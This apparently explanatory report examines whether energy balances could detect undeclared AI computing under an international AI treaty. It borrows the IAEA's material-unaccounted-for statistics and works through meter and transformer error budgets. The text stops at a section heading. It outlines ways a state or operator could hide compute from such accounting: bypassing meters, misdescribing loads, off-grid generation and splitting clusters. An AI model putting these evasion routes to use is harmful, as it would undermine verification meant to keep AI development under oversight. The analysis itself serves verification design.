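# Energy Accounting and the Statistical Detection of Diverted Power

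## What energy accounting is and what it would be asked to find

Energy accounting compares the energy that enters a system with the energy consumed by its users, held in storage and lost in its equipment, to judge whether the difference is too large to be error. Electricity utilities do this to look for theft and gas companies to look for leaks, and nuclear inspectors apply the same arithmetic to uranium and plutonium. A government or international inspectorate that wanted to limit large-scale computing, for instance under a treaty on artificial intelligence, might use it to look for undeclared computers. It would then need to know how much of a large metered flow could go to unauthorized computation before the difference became too large to be error.

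Data centres consumed an estimated 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of world demand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*, which also cites a forecast of 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. One percent of the 2024 figure, drawn steadily all year, is about 470 megawatts, enough to run some 360,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI processors, the usual unit of comparison in this field. Whether anyone would notice one percent missing depends on the quality of the meters and on how well engineers know the losses. In this report, diverted power means power that someone uses for a purpose they have not declared or had authorized, whether or not a meter recorded it.

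### The balance equation

Power is the rate at which energy flows. A machine that draws one megawatt (MW) uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy in an hour and 24 MWh in a day. Billing meters record energy, while chip specifications give power, so comparing the two requires choosing a time period.

Energy changes form but its total stays the same. Whatever enters a closed boundary during a given period must therefore either leave again or still be inside at the end. To make use of this, the accountant chooses a balance area: a part of a system with a defined boundary, across which someone measures or estimates every flow. A single building can serve, or a town behind one substation, or a country. For that area and that period,

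energy in = measured use + loss + change in storage + unaccounted-for energy.

Loss is the energy that wires and transformers turn into heat on the way to the customer, and utilities mostly estimate it instead of metering it. Change in storage is positive when batteries or reservoirs end the period fuller than they began. Unaccounted-for energy is what remains after the subtraction. Physical energy always balances, so any remainder comes from records that are wrong or incomplete. Because it is calculated and not metered, unaccounted-for energy includes every error in the other terms along with any theft, and it can be negative.

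Suppose a substation feeds an industrial district, and its meter records 2,400 MWh in one day, an average of 100 MW. The customers' meters add up to 2,290 MWh. Engineers estimate the loss at 3% of the input, or 72 MWh, and a large battery ends the day holding 10 MWh more than it started with. That leaves 2,400 − 2,290 − 72 − 10 = 28 MWh unaccounted for, equivalent to a steady load of nearly 1.2 MW. A hidden data centre could explain the gap, but so could a substation meter that reads 1% high or a true loss of 4% instead of 3%, each of which would account for 24 MWh by itself. Distinguishing a diversion from such errors takes a statistical test, and the best-developed one comes from nuclear safeguards.

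### From megawatts to chips

Computation shows up in an energy balance because a chip must draw current to compute. Each switching transistor moves a little electric charge, and the energy spent moving it becomes heat in the chip. Almost all the electricity a computing facility uses ends up as heat, since the signals that carry results out take very little energy and the air moved by the fans warms the room as it comes to rest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore uses the same figure, about 10 MW, for the electrical draw and the heat output of a facility with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s. Computation always leaves this trace, but the trace doesn't distinguish it from other uses of electricity, such as an electric furnace of the same wattage.

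Converting megawatts into chips requires a figure for power per chip. NVIDIA's *DGX H100 datasheet* gives a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kW each. Using the same datasheet, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s. The rest of this report therefore uses 1.3 kW per H100, which includes its share of the rest of the server. At that rate, the 28 MWh missing from the industrial district would run about 900 H100s for the day.

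Other published figures differ mainly in which equipment they include. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* lists a typical 5,600 watts for a board of eight processors, or 700 watts each for the processors alone. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) starts from the same 70 MW for 100,000 chips and reaches about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each, after adding servers and network switches. Cooling the building takes additional power. Air conditioning has historically used 25 to 40% of the electricity in air-cooled data centres on land, which would raise 1.3 kW to between 1.7 and 2.2 kW. For a building with heavy cooling, the conversion therefore overstates how many H100s a diverted megawatt would run.

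Newer hardware has the opposite effect, and probably a larger one. Teague and colleagues' upper figure for a cluster of Nvidia's later H200 or B200 chips is 200 MW per 100,000 chips, or 2 kW per chip, but each of those chips also does more work than an H100. Proposals for AI agreements therefore measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is any quantity of AI chips that can match one H100, at 989 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that rate holds, hardware two years newer than the H100 needs only about 0.5 kW per H100-equivalent, and a diverted megawatt can run nearly 2,000 H100-equivalents instead of 770. The 1.3 kW figure is sound for H100s but too high per H100-equivalent for current chips, so an inspector who relied on it would underestimate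 the computing capacity behind a given gap in the energy accounts.

### Three ways to hide a load

If the industrial district also contained 1,000 undeclared H100s, they would draw 1.3 MW, or about 31 MWh a day. Their effect on the balance would depend on how their owner gets the electricity.

The owner might tap the line upstream of the meter or tamper with the meter so that it reads low. The substation still records the extra 31 MWh but the customers' meters do not, so unaccounted-for energy rises from 28 to 59 MWh.

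Alternatively, the owner might describe the building as a cold store or a metal works, let the meter run and pay the bill. Input and measured use both rise by 31 MWh, so the remainder stays at 28 MWh and the diverted power is recorded as legitimate consumption.

Or the owner might install a generator. If the fuel arrives by truck and the power never enters the grid, no term in the district's equation changes.

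A supply balance can show only the load that bypasses the meter. Detecting misdescribed or self-generated power requires other evidence, such as inspections, fuel records or waste heat. This limitation matters when a government is hiding a project from other governments. Thieves bypass meters to avoid the bill or the utility's attention, but such a government has no bill to avoid and may well control the utility.

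### Power monitoring in proposals for AI agreements

Of the eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, five include monitoring power consumption to find hidden facilities. In an early one, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) class energy monitoring among the "national technical means", the methods a state can use without the consent of the state it is watching. The watching state would obtain grid data through espionage or measure grid activity with its own devices, then estimate the computing done at a site from the energy reaching it. As a precedent, they point to economists who have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and they call for more research on converting energy use into estimates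 of computing. The evasions they list are masking a data centre's energy use and building the data centre inside a power plant, where its computers could take electricity before it reached any meter on the grid.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) makes the more modest claim that states can broadly track one another's investment in power infrastructure without cooperation. This can reveal new capacity, but not what uses the power.

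Scher and Thiergart list two uses of power data. In one of these, "power grid analysis", a state watches grids and off-grid generation for unexplained large loads. They doubt that this would stop a determined state, because training methods that spread one run over many sites could replace a cluster of 100,000 H100s with twenty clusters of 5,000. Each would need about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to help find secret data centres. They add that the reactors on US naval vessels, of which there are at least 100, each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state could plausibly power even a large project covertly. They conclude that tracking chips from the factory onward is more promising, and that searching for data centres might work if only very large ones, above roughly 50,000 chips, were of concern.

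The other use, "power accounting", applies to a site that inspectors already know. They calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare it with what the site actually draws. An excess suggests undeclared chips. Power accounting uses an inventory of equipment where a supply balance uses customers' meters, so it can expose a load that the site's meter records accurately. However, it depends on inspectors calculating the expected draw accurately. Scher and Thiergart note that the comparison becomes difficult where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers. Even a 5% uncertainty in the predicted draw of 100,000 H100s would amount to 6.5 MW, enough for one of those clusters of 5,000.

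*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal, a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Its power monitoring relies on satellite images of the transmission lines that very large loads need. Inspectors would then visit sites with anomalously high consumption, and might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none had become a data centre. This is a sensible answer to misdescribed power, though inspectors would detect it by visiting the site and would use the electricity data only to decide where to go.

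Scher and colleagues also rate each method by the size of cluster it could help to find. For each cluster size, the table shows their rating of power monitoring for international verification, how long they say the cluster would take to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations, and the power and energy that the 1.3 kW conversion implies.

| H100s | Power | Energy per day | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Rating of power monitoring |
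|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3,120 MWh | 0.1 days | very useful |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 312 MWh | 1.2 days | very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 31 MWh | 12 days | none given |
| 100 | 130 kW | 3.1 MWh | 117 days | none given |
| 16 | 21 kW | 0.5 MWh | 2 years | none given |

The smallest cluster for which they consider the method useful is thus more than 600 times the size of the largest that the treaty would leave unmonitored. They acknowledge this, and for small clusters they turn to sales records, whistleblowers and similar sources. The table also implies that a prohibited run uses roughly 365 MWh in every row, because fewer chips take proportionately longer. Real runs use more, because the table's times assume chips working at their full rated speed, which real runs don't reach. The 365 MWh is less than four hours' supply for the industrial district above, and an evader can spread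 it over months.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain why smaller facilities are harder to pick out from a utility's customer records. A steady load of 10 MW is conspicuous but not unique. Comparable customers include 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide by one estimate, 137 cryptocurrency mines identified in the United States alone, and smelters, paper mills and large hospitals. At 100 kW, they number in the millions. This argument applies to misdescribed power, where the meter works but the stated use is false. It is of little help with bypassed power, where detection depends more on the size of the balance area than on the number of similar customers. A bypassed 1 MW might stand out behind a single substation, while 10 MW could go unnoticed in the accounts of a whole country.

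None of these proposals calculates the statistical sensitivity of power monitoring. Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Scher and colleagues name the method and indicate roughly how large a facility it might find, but they give no measurement error, false-alarm rate or probability of detection. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated data to report such rates for a neighbouring problem, telling whether a known and metered site is training a model. For an energy balance, the calculation has to begin with how much energy usually goes unaccounted for when nobody has diverted any.

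## Material unaccounted for: testing whether a balance closes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on this problem for half a century, with plutonium and uranium in place of electricity. Its safeguards, the checks it makes on civilian nuclear plants, aim to detect any diversion of material to weapons. The operator of a plant records everything that enters and leaves a balance area and, usually once a year, measures what is actually there. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the gap between the records and the measurement:

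MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

The first three terms give the book inventory, the amount that should be present according to the records. MUF is positive when some of that amount is missing and negative when the operator found more than the book inventory.

In some places MUF should be exactly zero. A reactor receives its fuel as sealed assemblies, which an inspector can count, and a count that comes out one short points to a bookkeeping mistake or a theft. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, separates such "item" areas from "bulk" areas, where material moves as powder, gas or solution and where it expects a MUF other than zero even from an honest operator. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, is a bulk plant. Its operator works out how much plutonium a tank holds from the volume of liquid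 and the concentration in a small sample, and both figures carry error. Some plutonium stays behind in the equipment, and some leaves in waste that instruments measure badly. For contaminated plutonium scrap at Japan's Tokai site, the measurement error ranged from 10 to 50%, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

### Deriving the alarm threshold

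Take a small plant that starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 985 kg and finds 53 kg at the end. The book inventory is 65 kg, so the MUF is 12 kg. Whether that is a lot depends on the measurements. Suppose the standard error is 7 kg on the year's receipts, 7 kg on its shipments and 1 kg on each of the two inventories. Independent errors partly cancel, so it is their squares that add:

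sigma² = 7² + 7² + 1² + 1² = 100, which makes sigma 10 kg.

Statisticians call this step error propagation. Sigma, the standard error of the balance, is the typical size of the MUF when nobody has taken anything. Here, the missing 12 kg is only 1.2 sigma.

The test assumes that in years without diversion, MUF follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation sigma. MUF then has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645 sigma, so an inspector who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate sets the alarm threshold there. In this plant the threshold is about 16 kg, so a MUF of 12 kg raises no alarm.

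Now suppose that someone diverts an amount D. The measurement errors are the same as before, but the curve moves up and centres on D. The chance that MUF passes the threshold becomes

detection probability = Φ(D/sigma − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If D equals the threshold, the detection probability is only 50%, because the errors are as likely to pull MUF below the line as to push it above. For 95%, the centre of the shifted curve has to stand a further 1.645 sigma above the threshold, so that only 5% of the curve remains below it. The detectable diversion is therefore 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 sigma, or 33 kg in the small plant.

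Both percentages are choices. A 1% false-alarm rate, the example in the IAEA's glossary, would raise the threshold to 2.33 sigma and the detectable diversion to 3.97 sigma. The 5% rate and a detection probability of 90 to 95% come from guidelines that the agency's outside safeguards advisers drew up in the 1970s.

### What "no alarm" establishes

When the small plant reports 12 kg missing and the test does not raise an alarm, measurement error alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one out of nine years without diversion. That is not evidence that nobody took anything. If someone had taken 28 kg, a measurement error of 16 kg in the other direction would have produced the same report, and errors at least that large in that direction occur 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result therefore excludes only diversions above about 28 kg. Even if the MUF were zero, the test could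 not exclude a diversion of up to 16 kg.

An operator can remove material, keep truthful records and rely on sigma to hide the loss, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. An operator who falsifies the records instead risks being caught by inspectors' own measurements. Diversion into MUF works best where sigma is large, so a dishonest operator has a reason to measure badly. Partly for this reason, the IAEA compares each plant's sigma with the value it expects from that type of plant.

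An alarm is also weak evidence by itself. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) surveyed the roughly 25 plants then operating worldwide to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make plutonium fuel. If each plant closed one balance a year, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce slightly more than one false alarm annually, and false alarms would probably outnumber real ones. That rate holds only if the estimate of sigma is accurate, and the usual test treats the estimate as exact. If the true sigma were twice the estimate, plants with no diversion would set off the alarm about 20% of the time.

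### Expected errors and the significant quantity

The IAEA judges the sensitivity of its material accounting against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, so a finished weapon can contain less. The agency's glossary also lists the relative standard error it expects when a plant closes its balance. Multiplying that error by 3.29 gives the detectable diversion as a share of the material.

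| Type of plant or store | Expected sigma | Detectable diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% | 13% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% | 82% |

According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), the agency set these values in the 1970s from the performance of plants at that time and has not revised them, although they can still serve as outer limits. The target values themselves are more recent, but they apply to single measurements, such as one laboratory's analysis of one sample. An inspector who wants a modern sigma for a whole plant has to calculate it from them by error propagation.

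With a measurement uncertainty of 1%, an annual balance can detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium only if the plant handles less than about 240 kg a year. Early plants were close to that limit. The reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, produced around 300 kg a year, so by this arithmetic the smallest diversion its annual balance could detect was 10 kg.

### Rokkasho

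The much larger Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, according to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) and training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Throughput and Material Unaccounted For (MUF) or Inventory Difference (ID) Evaluations*. Spent fuel contains about 1% plutonium, so the plant at full capacity would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With an expected error of 1%, sigma is 80 kg, the alarm threshold is 132 kg, and the detectable diversion is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

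Smaller diversions would very probably go undetected. Taking one significant quantity would shift the curve by a tenth of a sigma and raise the chance of an alarm from 5%, the rate when nothing is taken, to 6%. Taking ten would raise it to about 25%.

Shirley Johnson, who formerly led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, gave the same 80 kg figure as the critics, according to Kuperman and colleagues. She had also considered a better case, with an overall error of 0.7 to 0.8%, and conceded that the system would still fall far short of detecting 8 kg. With that error, the detectable diversion is between 184 and 211 kg.

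In 2014, the Japanese plant described above was scheduled to start commercial operation in 2016. It was still unfinished in September 2026 after repeated postponements, according to *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article that the site nuclear-news reposted. The 8,000 kg is therefore a design figure, and no operator has yet closed a full year's balance there at that throughput.

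### The dispute over whether accounting is enough

In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued against relying on such balances in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington. According to Lyman, Miller calculated a detectable diversion of 246 kg for Rokkasho, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg instead of 8,000. The IAEA's goal was and still is to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month. Miller argued that this was a fair standard for judging safeguards and that large plants could not meet it. The agency had already acknowledged the difficulty by using a looser standard, derived from 3.29 times the expected error times the throughput. It later dropped that standard, which Lyman suggests may have served to conceal how poor its ability to detect losses was.

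Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, revisited the argument in 2005 and found it still sound, but two of the supporting points are weaker than the conclusion. A measured shortfall of 123 kg would raise the alarm, and a diversion of 246 kg would do so 95 times in 100. Lyman instead describes 246 kg as the amount a diversion must exceed before anyone can conclude with 95% certainty that it happened. Lyman also treats the unchanged expected error, 1% in both 1990 and 2001, as the best sign that measurement had hardly improved. But the IAEA never revised the number, so its constancy is poor evidence either way.

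Neither point makes the annual balance precise enough to detect 8 kg missing from a throughput of 8,000 kg. Detecting it with the usual probabilities would require a sigma of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput. That is less than a thirtieth of the 1970s value and less than a twentieth of the value in Johnson's favourable case.

Lyman also proposes tolerating more false alarms, as airports do, but the gain would be modest. With sigma at 80 kg, a false-alarm rate of 20% lowers the detectable diversion from 263 to 199 kg. Even a rate of 50%, which would trigger an alarm in half of all years without diversion, lowers it only to 132 kg. Kuperman and colleagues add that frequent false alarms have led operators to ignore alarms or switch off detection systems.

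Ehinger and Johnson, replying from the safeguards side, accept the arithmetic. They write that the IAEA always knew its measurements would be too insensitive to detect the loss of one significant quantity at a commercial reprocessing plant, and added other measures for that reason. At Rokkasho these include about 70 camera systems and more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems. Some of the instruments follow the solution in the tanks, so that inspectors can compare each transfer with what the operator declared. Inspectors also checked the design during construction. They judged a little under 100 of the hundreds of vessels to matter for safeguards, and took part in calibrating them. A laser scanner recorded the pipework in three dimensions so that inspectors could look for later alterations. The other measures are seals, random samples and short-notice visits. Someone who wanted to remove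 200 kg would have to get it past all of these as well as the annual balance.

It is harder to say how much cameras and seals add, because they have no sigma and nobody can combine them with the balance into one detection probability the way the 3.29 rule combines measurement errors. Kuperman and colleagues call them a useful complement but no substitute for better accounting, because they cannot cover many of a plant's pipes, valves and pumps. Ehinger and Johnson acknowledge that inspectors could not verify every relevant design feature and that reviewing the camera images takes inspectors a great deal of time. The arrangement also depends on a cooperative operator, since the IAEA shares its laboratory at Rokkasho with others and draws its samples through the operator's equipment. Ehinger and Johnson see advantages in the shared laboratory but recommend independent measuring systems wherever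 possible.

An accident at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant provided something close to a test. A pipe feeding one of the tanks used for accounting leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Lyman recounts that in 2001 the operator and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had announced that frequent accounting, with balances closed much more often than once a year, was fully operational there. Yet the leak had run for eight months before the operator's safeguards department noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, even though nobody was trying to hide the loss, and finding the leak took another month. In the system's favour, accounting gave the first warning, while several of the plant's safety instruments were out of order. The loss was also smaller than the diversion an annual balance could detect, which would be about 300 kg at Thorp's capacity of 900 tonnes of fuel.

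### A large MUF with an innocent explanation

The test can also fail by flagging a plant from which nobody has taken anything. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai began making reactor fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides in 1988. By 1994 its MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. The operator attributed this to powder that had stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and had collected in cracks and corners.

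The operator had an instrument, developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory, for measuring this residue in place, but its overall error was about 15%. For 69 kg, that is an error of about 10 kg, so even if the whole amount was residue, measurements with the instrument could not rule out the diversion of 8 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, recover the plutonium and analyse it in a laboratory. The operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, cleaned out the old gloveboxes and installed new ones, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

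The recovered plutonium accounts for most of the gap, though the remainder could still have exceeded one significant quantity. The case also casts doubt on the test's main assumption, that MUF centres on zero when no material is diverted. Residue that builds up can push MUF in one direction, and a sigma calculated from measurement errors will not reveal this bias. An electricity balance has the same weakness if engineers consistently underestimate the losses in wires and transformers.

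### The same test on a one-gigawatt campus

If a computing campus draws a steady 1,000 MW and its energy balance has a standard error of 0.5% of the supply, sigma is 5 MW, the alarm threshold is 8.2 MW and the detectable diversion is 16.5 MW. That is enough to run about 12,700 H100s at 1.3 kW each. The 0.5% is an assumption, equal to what the IAEA expects of a plutonium fuel plant, and whether real meters and loss estimates can achieve it is a separate question.

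| Hidden H100s | Diverted power | In units of sigma | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 0.004 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 0.26 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 6.5 MW | 1.3 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 2.6 | 83% |
| 12,700 | 16.5 MW | 3.3 | 95% |

The test is no more likely to raise an alarm when 16 H100s are drawing diverted power than when no power is being diverted. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets 16 H100s as the limit for unmonitored clusters. The test would miss one of Scher and Thiergart's clusters of 5,000 H100s nearly two times in three.

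As at a plutonium plant, the absence of an alarm does not prove that nothing was diverted. A balance with 5 MW unaccounted for would not raise an alarm, but at 95% confidence the inspectors could rule out only diversions above about 13 MW, enough to power 10,000 H100s.

Electricity is in one respect easier to account for than plutonium. A campus stores very little of it, mostly in backup batteries, so the opening and closing inventories barely affect the balance. No residue collects in the wires to be discovered years later. Inspectors can also close a balance without shutting down and cleaning out the facility, so they could do it daily or hourly if that helped.

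Electricity is harder to account for in another respect, because missing energy cannot be recovered. At Tokai the dispute ended because the operator could open the equipment and recover the missing plutonium. Electricity leaves only heat, which soon escapes from the building. Inspectors can recalibrate the meters, recalculate the losses and search the buildings for undeclared chips, but an innocent explanation, such as a transformer with higher losses than its specification, would rest on calculation rather than on a recovered quantity.

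The target is also smaller relative to the flow. Computation has no agreed significant quantity, but the roughly 365 MWh needed for the smallest training run that the draft treaty prohibits can stand in for one. The campus uses 8.76 million MWh a year, so sigma for an annual balance is about 44,000 MWh, or 120 times the energy of the run. At Rokkasho, sigma is ten times the significant quantity. The ratio for the campus is therefore twelve times the ratio for the plutonium balance that Miller and Lyman considered inadequate.

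Chips, unlike electricity, are separate objects that inspectors can count, so a chip register resembles the IAEA's item areas, where any discrepancy calls for an explanation. The count has no measurement error that grows with the size of the campus, but it covers only the chips that inspectors know about or can find.

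## Meter error and why much of it does not average out

The calculation for the one-gigawatt campus assumed a balance with a standard error of 0.5%. Part of that error comes from the meters. Installing more meters reduces this part only if their errors are independent, but meters that have the same design, were calibrated at the same laboratory or are exposed to the same heat tend to err in the same direction.

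### How a revenue meter measures energy

A revenue meter, the kind a utility bills from, measures the voltage and the current of a circuit, multiplies the two and adds up the product over time. On an alternating-current grid both go through 50 or 60 cycles a second, so an electronic meter samples them many times per cycle. Motors and some other equipment draw a current that lags behind the voltage. The product is then negative for part of each cycle, during which energy flows back towards the grid. For smooth waves the average comes to

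power = U × I × cos φ,

where U and I are the effective voltage and current and φ is the angle between them. Engineers call cos φ the power factor. It is 1 when current and voltage move in step and 0.5 when the current lags by 60 degrees.

A meter cannot take the full voltage and current of a large site. The international specification for electricity meters, in the version adopted by Australia's measurement institute (NMI, 2022), allows direct connection only up to 690 volts. Above that, instrument transformers scale the voltage and current down. A site drawing 200 MW at 132,000 volts and a power factor of 0.95 takes about 920 amperes in each of its three wires. Current transformers with a ratio of 1,000 to 1 and voltage transformers with a ratio of 1,200 to 1 would reduce these to less than one ampere at 110 volts. The meter would then measure about 170 watts, which is multiplied by 1.2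 million to recover the 200 MW. If either ratio is off by 0.2%, the result is also off by 0.2%, even if the meter itself is accurate.

Transformers also shift the timing of the signal slightly, which changes the angle φ. *S-E-07—Specifications for the approval of measuring instrument transformers*, from the Canadian government department ISED, therefore defines a phase-angle correction as well as a ratio error. The correction depends on the circuit's power factor. For a small shift δ, the relative error in power is about δ × tan φ. A shift of 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) has almost no effect at a power factor of 1, but causes an error of 0.1% at 0.95 and 0.5% at 0.5.

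### What an accuracy class promises

Buyers choose meters and transformers by accuracy class. NMI defines a class by requirements meant to keep errors within specified limits under specified operating conditions. The number in the class name is one such limit, in percent, not a standard deviation, so it does not indicate how errors are distributed within the limit. A thousand class 0.2 meters that all read 0.19% high would comply.

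The international standard for meters is IEC 62053-22, which IEC's *Electricity metering equipment* (2020) updated. The IEC 61869 series covers instrument transformers. An S in the class name means that the limits apply down to about 1% of rated current. All limits in the table are plus or minus.

| Equipment and condition | Class 0.2S | Class 0.5S |
|---|---|---|
| Meter, 5% of rated current and above, power factor 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
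| Meter, 1 to 5% of rated current, power factor 1 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Meter, 10% of rated current and above, power factor 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Current transformer ratio, 20 to 120% of rated current | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Current transformer ratio, 5% of rated current | 0.35% | 0.75% |
| Current transformer ratio, 1% of rated current | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| Current transformer phase shift, 20 to 120% of rated current | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

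Voltage transformers have no S classes, because grid voltage hardly varies. Class 0.2 allows them a ratio error of 0.2% and a phase shift of 10 minutes of arc.

In the United States, the error limits for high-accuracy meters used to have their own standard, C12.20. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) merged it into the general metering code, C12.1, in *American National Standard for Electric Meters* (2022), and issued the code's current edition in 2026. According to ANSI's summary of the code, meters of classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 must be accurate to within those percentages at full load.

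In ANSI's *American National Standard for Electricity Meters 0.2 and 0.5 Accuracy Class* (1997), the load test for class 0.2 allows a deviation of 0.2% over most of the range and 0.4% at the lightest load. The deviation is measured from the same meter's performance at a reference current, not from the true value. A meter with the same offset at every load would therefore pass, and only calibration against an outside standard would reveal the offset.

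### How operating conditions change the error

For very large connections, a grid code may limit the error of the whole installation. Elexon's *Code of Practice One* (2012), from the company that settles accounts in the British electricity market, covers circuits rated above 100 megavolt-amperes, which is 100 MW at a power factor of 1. It requires current transformers and meters of class 0.2S and voltage transformers of class 0.2, and it sets these overall limits:

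| Current, as a share of the rated current | Power factor | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 120% | 1 | ±0.5% |
| 5 to 10% | 1 | ±0.7% |
| 1 to 5% | 1 | ±1.5% |
| 10 to 120% | 0.5 lagging to 0.8 leading | ±1.0% |

The UK government's *Private Network Agreement Annex 7* (2017) contains the same limits. Elexon's *Code of Practice 1* (2025) is the current version of the code.

The relative error grows at light load, but the error in megawatts shrinks. On a circuit rated at 200 MW, the error limit is 1 MW at full load and 0.06 MW when the circuit carries 4 MW. An inspector comparing measured power with chip counts should therefore worry most about meter error on the busiest circuits.

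The code applies these limits at the reference conditions in the meter's specification, so departures from those conditions can add further error. ANSI's 1997 limits for class 0.2 meters allow an extra 0.1% for a 10% change in voltage and another 0.1% for a 2% change in frequency. Heat from the current inside the meter may add 0.2% in the small-current types used with transformers and 0.4% in larger ones. A separate weather test runs three sample meters at 50 °C and again at −20 °C.

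Power electronics, including computer power supplies, produce harmonics, which are distortions that repeat at multiples of the grid frequency. Multiplying voltage by current still gives the right power if the instruments follow the distorted wave accurately. The transformer classes don't guarantee this because they apply only at the rated frequency. ANSI's 2022 code includes six tests of meters with distorted waveforms, among them sharp pulses and waves that cross zero several times per cycle. The 2020 edition of the international standard added tests with rapidly changing loads and with disturbances between 2 and 150 kilohertz, according to IEC. AI training can cause rapid load changes because thousands of chips may pause and resume together.

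### An error budget for one large connection

Converting error limits into a standard error requires an assumption about how errors are distributed within the limits. A common one is that every value inside them is equally likely, which makes the standard error the limit divided by √3. The error budget below applies this to the 200 MW site, with its power factor of 0.95, using the accuracy classes in Elexon's code. The allowance for operating conditions is an assumption, and the allowance for recording is the 0.1% difference that the code permits between the meter and the stored data.

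| Component | Limit | Standard error | Share of sigma² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter at reference conditions | 0.2% | 0.115% | 25% |
| Temperature, voltage and frequency | 0.1% | 0.058% | 6% |
| Current transformer ratio | 0.2% | 0.115% | 25% |
| Voltage transformer ratio | 0.2% | 0.115% | 25% |
| Current transformer phase shift | 0.1% | 0.055% | 6% |
| Voltage transformer phase shift | 0.1% | 0.055% | 6% |
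| Recording | 0.1% | 0.058% | 6% |
| Whole metering point | | 0.23% | 100% |

The instrument transformers together account for about 62% of sigma². At a power factor of 0.5, their phase shifts alone would make up most of the total. Sigma for the site is 0.46 MW, so with the error from this one metering point alone, the smallest detectable diversion would be 1.5 MW, enough to power nearly 1,200 H100s. That figure excludes errors from loss estimates and other meters.

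Each phase has its own pair of transformers, and the result depends on the assumption that all three pairs have similar errors, as units from one production batch might. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, sigma would fall to 0.18%, and the meter would become the largest contributor.

The classes alone do not guarantee the overall limit either. A meter and two transformers that each read 0.2% high would together read 0.6% high, which exceeds the 0.5% allowed. Elexon therefore expects some meters to need correction for their transformers' errors, and requires evidence for the values used. Those errors depend on the burden, the electrical load that the wiring and instruments place on the transformer, so the test certificates must either give the errors at the actual burden or provide enough information to calculate them.

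Correction can reduce meter error substantially. If engineers measured each ratio and the meter's own error to within 0.05% and corrected the phase shifts almost completely, sigma would fall to about 0.1%. Most of the remaining error would come from operating conditions and recording.

### Random and shared error

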